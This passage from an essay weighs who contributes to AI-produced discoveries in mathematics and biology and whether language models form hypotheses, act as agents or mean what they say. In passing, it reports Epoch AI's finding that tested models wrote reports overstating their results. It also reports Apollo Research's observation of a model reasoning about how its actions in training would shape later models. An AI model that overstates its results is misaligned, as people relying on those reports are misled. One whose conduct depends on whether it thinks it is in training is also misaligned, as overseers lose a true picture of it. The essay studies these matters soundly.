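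Anthropic (2026) states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". That phrase describes the search, but Impagliazzo and Paturi had supplied the question, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. Anthropic's researchers also worked with Claude on the presentation, and Novaknown reports that the first version of OpenAI's answer was so hard to read that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

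Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a proof checker. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, and at Anthropic other AI models made that comparison. Szeider found OpenAI's formal statement correct. It gave a slightly slower running time, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi are examining the result with Ryan Williams of MIT. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

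The second case comes from number theory. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The number of elements x in a class group for which 5x = 0 is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on). In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted, among other things, that this number averages exactly 2 over the imaginary quadratic fields, the systems built from square roots of negative numbers. If the number were always 1 or 5, it would have to be 5 for a quarter of the fields to give that average.

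Google DeepMind posted a proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture on 2 December 2026. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a system of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, produced the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. According to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, nobody had shown that the average in the conjecture was even bounded. Cogentic first showed that it grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, and then that it is bounded. The researchers pressed for the exact value, and the system showed that the average is greater than 1 and finally that it is 2.

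One of its ideas is simple enough to give here. Instead of working with 5x = 0 directly, it introduced a second element y and the two relations

2x = y and 2y = −x.

Together the relations give 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. Each relation has degree three, and mathematicians had known since 1971 how to handle the corresponding problem for 3. The work that followed was much harder and included applying a theory of flows on spaces of lattices that number theorists rarely use for such problems.

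Pagano understood enough of the proof to extract its main idea only after it was complete. He then generalised the method to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents, which used it to prove further results. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that Pagano did his doctorate under Lenstra, so he was unusually well placed to understand what the agents had done.

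In a third case, the person was not a mathematician. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the function the hypothesis is about. This produced a new lower bound, a more modest result than a proof of the hypothesis.

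The biological cases are less clear. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic's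 AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The New York Times*, 2026).

Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), is a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them against one another. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it why certain pieces of mobile DNA occur in so many species of bacteria. The hypothesis it ranked highest was that the DNA takes tails from many different viruses, and so can enter the different bacteria those viruses infect. The Imperial team had already confirmed this in the laboratory but had not published it. However, they had published in 2023 that the DNA takes viral tails, so the system had to add only that the tails come from many different viruses, which is a smaller step than it seems in accounts that omit the 2023 paper.

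| Discovery | Who posed the problem | Who proposed the answer | Who or what tested it | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Impagliazzo and Paturi, in 1999 | Models at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Lean | Researchers who posted simpler proofs; three specialists are examining it |
| Average of 2 in the Cohen–Lenstra case | Cohen and Lenstra, in 1984; DeepMind's team pressed for the exact value | Cogentic | Reviewing agents, then Lean | Pagano, who generalised the method |
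| Lower bound for the zeta function | Sumner, who asked for something harder | A Claude model | Its own numerical checks, during the search | Anthropic, which published it |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | Anthropic; how closely people guided the search is disputed | About 950 Claude agents, on Anthropic's account | Function still unknown in early October | Anthropic; Mestre disputes that it was new |
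| Spread of mobile DNA between bacteria | Penadés and colleagues | The co-scientist, after the team had reached the same answer | The team's earlier experiments | The team, who already believed it |

### Guidance, belief and novelty

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) gives a common summary of the division of labour, in which people set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. People did set the agenda in all five cases. According to Anthropic, however, they didn't supply the initial strategies for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Nor did they for the lower bound for the zeta function, where the one person involved had no strategy to supply.

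Sumner's second prompt mattered because the model had stopped after 650 failures, but a timer set to send "try again" every few hours would have done as well. A fair way to judge someone's contribution is by how much they had to know about the subject to make it. By that standard, Sumner contributed very little to the mathematics, and Pagano contributed a good deal, though mostly after the agents had finished the first proof. The dispute over the enzyme system remains open partly because nobody outside Anthropic can judge the researchers' contribution without seeing what they asked for and when.

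Willison (2026) collected some of the prompts that Anthropic's researchers used to push a Claude model to find weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. One researcher complained that models assume such problems are impossible and need "a good amount of prompting" before they will try. Others rejected the model's choice of target and insisted on a result worth publishing. This fits Felin and Holweg's account, since the researchers believed in a result before they had evidence for it, and the model did the work of looking for it.

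In another case, an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's conjectured limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. A system that spends as much effort on refuting a conjecture as on proving it has an advantage over experts who all believe it. So data-belief asymmetry, which Felin and Holweg present as a human strength, can also keep people from looking for a disproof.

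Establishing that a result is new is often harder than establishing that it is true. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had found solutions already in print, as Live in the Future recounts. The proofs were correct and finding them was useful, but they were not new. Bloom later added his name to a paper endorsing the result about unit distances.

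People's contributions are harder to trace when their work is unpublished, because nobody can look it up. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can predict infinite speeds. The company used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to The Next Web. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. If Buckmaster was right, people contributed a promising direction, which is often the most valuable part of a hypothesis, but the agents still had to get from that direction to a proof.

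People also contribute by taking a result further. In *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000*, the number theorist Kimura (2026) worked out an explicit constant implied by an argument that OpenAI had released. He combined it with existing tables and a sieve to list all 16,453,493 such fields. Previous lists had stopped at class number 100. Using a result this way is a more demanding form of acceptance than endorsing it, because a mistake in the original would probably have invalidated the new work. AI systems also contributed to Kimura's paper.

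### Research that failed

A list of discoveries is a biased sample, since companies seldom announce the problems their models failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a fairer test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). People had recently devised a new method of training AI systems, and Epoch asked models that had not seen it to invent one that worked as well. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

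In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, and the original researchers then judged both results and rejected them. Two questions is a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had their own answers in mind. But they were also the people best placed to notice when a result only looked finished.

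These failures contrast with the mathematical work, where a checker accepts or rejects each proof. A system can therefore make thousands of bad attempts and still identify the one that succeeded. An agent looking for a better training method runs expensive experiments with noisy results, and has to judge whether an improvement is real. The overstated reports suggest that this judgement was part of the problem. The same difference would explain how a model could try 650 failed ideas about the zeta function with little harm to the final result.

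Choosing experiments doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least for the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The person or model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, so it could get roughly as far with 43 hours of computing as that expert got with 100. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

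This result is surprising because Liu and colleagues found that poor experimental design caused nearly all of their agents' errors. Part of the explanation may be that the models differ. The tasks differ too, because Liu and colleagues gave their variables random names, whereas a model working on AI research can draw on thousands of papers about which experiments are usually worth running. The people in *TasteVal* also worked on problems that someone else had set. An agent might be excellent at selecting the next informative experiment and still not generate the unusual method that Epoch AI was looking for.

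### Hypotheses or evidence

In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn (2025) ask whether an AI system's output could itself be evidence, rather than a hypothesis that people or instruments then test. Their example is an imaginary system called AlphaPot, modelled on a real one that reconstructs broken Iberian pottery. AlphaPot has learned from scans of many pots, and it accurately restores broken ones whose original shape is known. An archaeologist gives it a pot with crucial pieces missing. Khosrowi and Finn ask whether the restored shape is evidence about where the pot came from, or a guess that needs evidence.

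On the Bayesian view, which they treat as a minimum, anything that makes a hypothesis more probable is evidence for it. As an invented example, suppose an archaeologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a pot had a spout, and AlphaPot restores it with one. Suppose the system adds a spout to 90% of pots that had one and to 10% of pots that didn't. The probability that the pot had a spout and the system added one is 0.27, and the probability that it had none and the system added one is 0.07. The probability that the pot had a spout therefore rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. If the system added spouts to both kinds of pot equally often, its output would change nothing. An output's value as evidence therefore depends on the system's track record, even though an untested system may produce an identical output.

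Khosrowi and Finn ask what kind of evidence AlphaPot's output is. A sceptic could object that the information was already in the training scans, just as a sum is already implicit in the numbers. Their first reply uses an idea from Wendy Parker, who studies computer simulation. The output can be higher-order evidence, which means evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who has never seen the scans learns from AlphaPot that the scans, taken together, favour a spout.

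Their second, bolder answer is that the output would be new evidence to anyone unable to find the pattern, and they call this synthetic evidence. Nobody has written down the rules of Iberian pottery, so the system has to find a pattern for itself, and on some philosophical views a pattern exists only once something has picked it out and represented it. The argument depends on such a view. If patterns are already in the pots, AlphaPot has uncovered what the scans contained, and Parker's weaker description is enough. Either way, the archaeologist learns the same thing about the spout, and she should be careful not to count the evidence twice if she formed her own opinion by looking at the same pots.

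Khosrowi and Finn draw no sharp line between hypothesis and evidence, since a claim that needs support in one inquiry can give support in another. They also warn against taking words such as "recognise" to mean that the system has mental states. So one can accept that AlphaPot supplies evidence, as a thermometer does, without accepting that it forms hypotheses. To someone who had never heard of the Imperial experiments, the co-scientist's answer about viral tails was a hypothesis, and if the system had a good record on such questions, the fact that it gave this answer was also some reason to believe it.

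### From a discovery to a hypothesis

It is tempting to argue that an AI system found something new and true, so it must have formed a hypothesis. This doesn't follow. In 1769 Euler conjectured, among other things, that no fifth power is the sum of only four other fifth powers. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin had a computer search for a counterexample, and it found

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

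The computer refuted a conjecture nearly two centuries old by adding up fifth powers. Nobody supposes that it had a hypothesis about 144.

Claude can't have found its algorithm for 3-SAT in this way. Even if a proof were only 1,000 tokens long and each token came from a list of 100, there would be 10^2000 possible texts, and 14 million tokens would be enough to write out only 14,000 of them. Something must have narrowed the search enormously, but several processes could have done that, and not all of them require hypotheses. Natural selection, for example, produces eyes and wings without trying every arrangement of cells, and it involves no hypotheses.

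The effect of a failure on the next attempt matters more. When four fifth powers did not add up to another fifth power, the 1966 program moved on to the next four on its list, as it would have done anyway. A chemist who finds no silver in a solution uses that result to choose the next test. There also has to be a claim that could be true or false, and from which one can make predictions. In natural selection, failure affects what comes next, since badly adapted animals leave fewer descendants, but there is no such claim.

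The work on the zeta function is quite similar. The agents tested proposed statements about the function by calculating whether they agreed with the known zeros, as true statements should. Cogentic's design goes further. 凤凰网 describes how several agents attempt a proof separately while others review the drafts, assuming that every step is wrong and every citation invented until shown otherwise. When the reviewers reject a draft, the system keeps any intermediate results that hold up, checks them again and enters them in a permanent record. It also records dead ends so that later attempts can avoid them. Claims in this system are therefore provisional, and their status affects what happens next. Anthropic's statement about the 3-SAT algorithm, by contrast, gives a date and a number of tokens, which don't show how the model treated its ideas along the way.

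Engineers designed Cogentic's rules, but that doesn't mean the scepticism in the system is theirs. Scientists also follow rules that other people designed, and a referee who doubts a paper because the journal asked her to is still doubting it. A better objection is that the list of dead ends might not guide the search as it appears to, and the agents could be producing one plausible draft after another regardless of it. Researchers could test this by adding a false dead end, or removing a true one, and seeing whether later attempts change, much as Zhang and Li reversed the evidence in their data files.

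The same standard applies to research that fails. Leverrier's idea about Vulcan was a hypothesis even though the planet did not exist, and some of the 650 failed ideas about the zeta function may have been hypotheses in the same sense. Epoch AI's models present a different problem, which is overclaiming in their reports. A researcher who claims more than the experiments showed is promoting the claim and no longer treating it as a hypothesis open to test.

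## Whether language models are agents

The Claude model that worked on the zeta function spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. We would say that a mathematician who ran a team like that was acting for a goal. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as the capacity to act on the world and on, or with, other agents. The model has that capacity if its outputs count as acts, but philosophers disagree about what makes something an act. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a symposium report, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it is a subject or is responsible for what it does.

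Three systems will help to compare the philosophers' accounts. The first is a bare model, which has only been pretrained and continues the text "The car will not start because". The second is the chatbot that named the battery as the cause. Developers trained it further on human ratings. The third is an imaginary AI agent that a garage asks to move its booking system to new software. This booking agent works for four days, reading the old code, writing new code, running tests, keeping notes and fixing what fails.

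### Learning what helps later

An action has instrumental value if it helps to bring about a goal later, whatever it achieves at the time. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses this idea to separate two ways of training a network. In supervised learning, an algorithm compares each output with a correct one and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. In reinforcement learning, the system takes a series of steps, and the algorithm favours steps that lead to a high total reward:

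G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Suppose the booking agent can either patch one failing test or write a tool that compares the old system's answers with the new one's. The patch earns a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The tool earns nothing immediately but makes five later repairs possible, each with a reward of 1, so its total reward is larger (5 rather than 1). A system that has learned to choose the tool for this reason is sensitive to instrumental value. Butlin holds that such systems are agents and that systems trained only by supervised learning are not.

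He later applied the test to language models, and Sorbonne Université's teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* report his conclusions. A model trained only to predict text is a borderline case, because it passes only if it also learns systematically from its prompt. A chatbot trained on ratings passes, with a qualification. Each rating applies to a whole reply, so the early words can get credit for how well the reply ends. But if people rated each reply separately, training did not reward the chatbot for asking the driver a question in order to give a better answer two messages later.

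Butlin's clearest case of agency is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its failed attempts and uses the results in its next attempt. The booking agent does much the same, so it should easily qualify as an agent by Butlin's standard.

Butlin thinks a system can be an agent without having desires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, whose Radioman turns on every radio he comes across but sees nothing good about doing so. Radioman has a state that makes him act, but it seems wrong to say that this state gives him a reason to turn on radios. Butlin therefore adds two conditions for desire. The system must use the goal in practical reasoning, and it must have acquired its goals through a process that tends to make them fit together, as people's desires change when they conflict. The booking agent may well meet the first condition, but it probably fails the second because the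 garage gave it the goal. The second condition may be too strict, since a newborn baby wants milk before any such process has had time to work.

### Five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung scores systems on five dimensions, each a matter of degree. The low scores for autonomy and efficacy in the first two columns of the table are his own, and the other entries come from applying his definitions.

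| Dimension | Bare model | Chatbot | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states and restoring them after a disturbance | Minimal at most | Minimal | Higher, since it tries another way when one fails |
| Autonomy: functioning without someone's intervention, and learning | Very low, since it waits for text | Very low, since it waits for a message | Needs a request, then runs for days |
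| Efficacy: affecting the world without a go-between | None | None, since the driver has to act | Changes the software itself |
| Planning: making choices that depend on one another over time | Little | Some, within a reply | Over several days |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons one can reflect on | Doubtful | Disputed | Disputed |

Goal-directedness is the only property a system must have to be an agent. Dung attributes a minimal goal to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. He thinks a large language model does, because the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it aims to predict text accurately. This is doubtful for the bare model, which doesn't seek out or maintain any state either. It may differ from the calculator only in that its outputs are harder to work out.

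Researchers can test for more demanding forms of goal-directedness. Psychologists teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food repellent by pairing it with illness. A rat that then presses less must have connected the lever with the food and the food with its new value, while a rat that presses as before is acting from habit. Researchers could try something similar by telling the booking agent on the second day that the garage no longer wants text-message reminders. An agent acting from habit would keep testing the reminder code because such tests had usually helped. One that represented the goal would stop running the tests and preparing for them without being told to.

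Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, the booking agent is more of an agent than the chatbot. The rule can't rank the booking agent against a cat, which plans less far ahead but starts moving without a request. Millière and Buckner, drawing on Dung, say that language models are more like passive tools than actors that start things themselves. That describes the chatbot fairly, but an engineer could build the booking agent around the same network. The system's scores for autonomy and efficacy would rise as soon as it had tools and permission to keep running. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether a network is an agent without saying what it is connected to.

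### A history of one's own

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) looks for a threshold for agency rather than degrees of it, because people rely on machines but trust agents, and they need to know which they are dealing with. Under its definition, something is an agent if things can be up to it. For example, whether a cat scratches the couch can be up to the cat, but whether it sheds hair cannot.

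Three factors limit what is up to an agent. The first is its accessible history, which is what the individual agent has learned and achieved. The second is its adaptive repertoire, the set of ways it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend. The third is its environment. Each factor both shapes the agent's actions and changes as a result of them. An agent must also form new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking any object it finds.

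The bare model has no accessible history beyond its prompt, and the chatbot's may go back only to the start of the conversation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the systems of 2024 were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the systems should do and learn. But they thought one could argue that the residents of Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident is a language model with a biography, a memory and plans, were genuine agents inside the simulation. The town's designers disagreed, and compared the residents to animated Disney characters.

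The booking agent meets more of the conditions. Its notes from the first day shape its work on the third, it adds to its repertoire by writing a tool, and the code it has already changed limits what it can do next. It is less clear whether it forms new goals. It built the comparison tool to complete the move, and will presumably keep no record of it afterward. It would be closer to the monkey if it kept its notes between jobs and began building such tools without being asked.

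### The bacterium and the library

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set conditions that extra tools and memory can't satisfy. Their model of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which meets all three:

- Individuality: the bacterium produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- Normativity: because it has to keep itself going, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks.
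- Interactional asymmetry: the bacterium is the source of its behaviour and regulates its exchange with the environment. A hospital patient whom a nurse feeds gets what he needs, but he isn't the one acting.

A person also meets the conditions at another level, through a network of habits that sustain one another and make up an identity. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher works hard to get a sentence right partly because of that identity.

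Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models fail the first two conditions outright. A model fails the first because people build and maintain it, and because it is hard to say which individual would be the agent, with candidates including the weights, the growing text and the hardware. It fails the second because nothing matters to the model, and nothing goes badly for it when it falls short of the formula its developers use to define success. Its outputs have the structure of purposeful behaviour because it was trained on purposeful writing. They say it fails the third condition only in part, because although a prompt starts the model off, the text it writes affects what it does next, and memory and tools increase that effect.

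Floridi has described language models as agency without intelligence, so he grants that they act but denies that they reason. Barandiaran and Almendros, whose paper cites him, take the opposite view and would rather call them collective intelligence without agency.

They say that a model fails the first condition because it is not the product of its own activity. That is true of pretraining, which uses text that people wrote. But reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts, so the finished network is partly the product of what it did. The second condition is harder for the model to meet, because it did not set the standard for success.

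But the normativity condition may be the wrong test for agency. Suppose the booking agent had to pay for its own computing out of what the garage paid it, and would shut down if it ran out of money. Some outcomes would then be bad for its survival, but it could still write exactly the same code in the same order. It would be strange if this work became action only because the agent had to cover its computing costs. A defender of the condition could say that a bank balance is too superficial a form of self-maintenance, because a living thing is at risk in every part of its body. That may be so, but then the condition looks more like a definition of life than of agency.

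Barandiaran and Almendros also compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some of his agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. The comparison slightly strengthens the case for the booking agent's agency, since it also leaves itself notes. They would reply that the man in the film is alive, so whether the booking agent qualifies again depends on the first two conditions.

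### Intentions

On the standard theory of action, intention distinguishes an action from something that merely happens, and intention is usually explained by beliefs and desires. A driver turns the key because he wants to leave and believes that turning it will start the engine. If the noise wakes a neighbour, waking her is also something he did, even though he didn't mean to, because he intended to turn the key. A sneeze is not an action because it involves no such intention.

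The theory excludes the bare model fairly easily, because it seems to have no desire that persists across the texts it continues. The other two cases depend on whether the system has beliefs and desires. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so best explains behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this view to a resident of Smallville whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into her plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without this goal, little would unify her conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape.

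They reach the same verdict from the view that desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This view has the advantage of explaining mistakes. If the booking agent wrongly believes that the garage closes at five, it will reject appointments for half past five because it has a false belief and a sensible desire.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that such descriptions are useful for prediction but deny that they show what a system really is. They cite Daniel Dennett's observation that it is practical to predict a chess program by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen, and they prefer to call AI agents "agentic tools". Yet Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett as holding that any system one can predict well in this way is a believer "in the fullest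 sense of the word". Freire and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that real intention involves more than such patterns of behaviour. The candidates they mention are independently generated goals and participation in shared activity.

Dung offers another candidate. His intentional agents have beliefs and can also consider their reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. The booking agent may write that it chose one database over another because the garage's staff already knew it. Like other written reasoning, this is limited evidence of how it made the choice. A better test would be to tell the agent that the staff do not know the database after all, and see whether it reconsiders. Dung presents reflection as part of a sufficient condition and leaves open whether it is necessary, which seems wise, because people do most things without examining their reasons.

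### Goals that come from someone else

The garage chose the booking agent's goal, and developers trained the agent to pursue the goals it is given. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that having goals set by others in this way counts against agency, and that AI systems operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives" and do not show true goal-directed behaviour.

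Objecting that a system is rigid is different from objecting that its goal came from outside it. A washing machine is rigid because it will run its cycle with no clothes inside. The booking agent isn't rigid in that way, because if the old database is unreadable, it may rebuild the bookings from confirmation emails, which nobody programmed it to do. So the objection to calling it an agent has to rest on where its goal came from.

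Evolution, upbringing and employers also give people goals. An accountant may get all her goals at work from her employer, but she still acts when she does the accounts. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil treat people and artificial systems alike in this respect, saying that every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature. Dung also wants any account of agency to be neutral about origins, partly because an account that ruled out artificial agents from the start couldn't be used to compare them. The accountant example supports neutrality better than this practical reason does.

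Someone could reply that the accountant accepted her job. She wants the salary, she could resign, and she would refuse to falsify the figures. Her employer's goal is one of several she has, and some of the others could overrule it. This reply is close to Butlin's demand that desires form a coherent set. It makes the objection much stronger, because the objection is now that the system has no other goals that could lead it to question its task.

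How far this is true of a given system is an empirical question. Suppose the garage tells the booking agent to delete repair records that the law requires the garage to keep. Developers train many models to object to such requests, and a model that objects is setting one aim against another. The aim that prevails also came from outside, but so did the accountant's honesty, if her parents taught it to her. The remaining difference is that experience may lead her, over the years, to reject some of what her parents taught her. The booking agent can reconsider its instructions during the job, but only its developers can change its weights.

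The origin of a goal seems to bear on autonomy and responsibility more than on agency itself. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man the desire to rob a bank. The man studies the guards' shifts, hires a car and changes the plan when a road is closed. We would doubt that the desire was truly his own, and we might not hold him responsible, but we would still say that he was acting.

A puppet is different because the puppeteer decides every movement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude puppets with their Reality Requirement, as Sorbonne Université explains it. Under this requirement, a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about each piece of its behaviour explain all of that behaviour. The garage's owner wanted a new booking system but had no view about which file the agent should open next, so the agent was not her puppet.

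### Mistakes and prompts

Barandiaran and Almendros support their verdict by claiming that models only react, and that they never "realize" their mistakes unless someone prompts them to look.

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a system notices its mistakes. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of success over 100 steps is

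0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step is effectively 99.8% reliable, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises to about 82%. To have the same chance over 1,000 steps, it would have to catch 99 errors in 100. So a system that regularly completes long tasks either makes very few mistakes or corrects most of them.

The 2026 results described in earlier sections suggest that systems correct themselves, though unevenly. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied revised a belief after a refutation in only about a quarter of the traces. One of Chauhan's agents gave up Newton's law when an orbit rotated. Claude wrote 14 million tokens in its search for the 3-SAT algorithm. Even one wrong token in 10,000 would have meant 1,400 errors, so the search must have had some way of recovering from them.

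In most of these cases something outside the model revealed the mistake, such as a failed test or an unexpected measurement. A defender of the older claim could count each such result as a prompt, but a failed test doesn't show which of the agent's beliefs is wrong, and people also discover many of their mistakes when something breaks. The older claim is stronger when nothing breaks. For example, the models that Epoch AI tested overstated their results in their reports, and no error message pointed this out.

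Language models do react, in the sense that somebody has to start the system. In the zeta function case, Sumner's request explains why the model was working on the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't explain any of the 650 ideas. An engineer could also have the booking agent start on a timer or whenever a booking fails, and a firefighter who waits for the alarm is still an agent. But the firefighter keeps thinking between alarms, while a language model computes nothing between calls. Long runs were also still unusual among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025.

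### Evidence about a model's own goals

None of this shows that a model has goals that outlast its task. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that a model sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape later models. This is evidence that a model can connect its present actions with distant effects, as sensitivity to instrumental value requires. The finding is also striking given the individuality condition, since the model was considering its own part in producing its successors.

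The model's reasoning doesn't show that it has a stable goal of its own. The reasoning occurred only sometimes, and a model that has read a great deal about AI training could write such a passage without the passage affecting what the model did next. Researchers could learn more by telling the model that a session is not part of training, then checking whether its choices change and whether they change in the same direction when the question is reworded. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, a position paper, gives a reason to doubt that the changes would be consistent. It argues that the underlying model remains stateless, partly random and sensitive to wording even with memory and tools, so one can't presume that it will sustain coherent goals. If the goal one attributes to a system changes whenever the prompt is rephrased, the attribution predicts very little, and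 by the interpretationist's standard the system has no such goal.

### Acting with a model

Barandiaran and Almendros describe a chatbot as a "library-that-talks", which lets people converse with an enormous body of writing. They say the conversation is real for the person, though there is no agent on the other side. They don't conclude that language models are unimportant or merely parrots. They keep the word "action" for what agents do, call what a machine does an "operation", and use "task" as a neutral word for either.

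Barandiaran and Almendros are mainly interested in how using a model affects the person. Some uses resemble having an assistant, as when someone asks for a summary in French that a five-year-old could follow. Others resemble using a notebook, which philosophers of the "extended mind" already count as part of a person's thinking. Unlike a notebook, though, the software can suggest words as the person writes. When a garage owner writes to her customers and the software keeps suggesting the rest of the sentence based on her earlier letters, she may accept words that she was about to write, or that she now thinks she was. They call this "midtended" agency because the intention forms partly in the exchange between the writer and the machine.

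They support this by describing what writing feels like, and offer no experiment. People have long signed letters that secretaries drafted, which suggests some caution about the claim. A language model's suggestion is different because it arrives while the writer is still making up her mind. An experimenter could look for the effect by having people write with and without suggestions and asking them, before and after, what they meant to say.

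Whether a system is considered an agent can also affect who is blamed for what it does. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that agency is a status that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer, rather than a property of individuals. It warns that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because responsibility then seems to move from the company to the model. The warning is sensible even if agency is a property of individuals. But people can still be held responsible for what an agent in their charge does, just as a dog's owner may have to pay damages when the dog bites someone.

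## Whether the outputs are intentional or creative

When a chatbot says that the battery is the most likely cause, one can ask whether the words mean that and, separately, whether anyone meant it. A photocopy of a love letter, for example, means what the letter means, even though the photocopier didn't mean anything by it. While the previous section dealt with intentions to act, this one deals with intentions to communicate, such as intending "battery" to refer to the car part rather than a row of guns.

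The answers affect the rest of the dispute because a hypothesis has to be something that could be true or false. If the chatbot's words mean nothing, it has not proposed a hypothesis, and there is nothing to test until a reader supplies one.

### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

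1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base much of their case for the first premise on ambiguous sentences. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call the statement false, because she meant the animal. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130 cm tall five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

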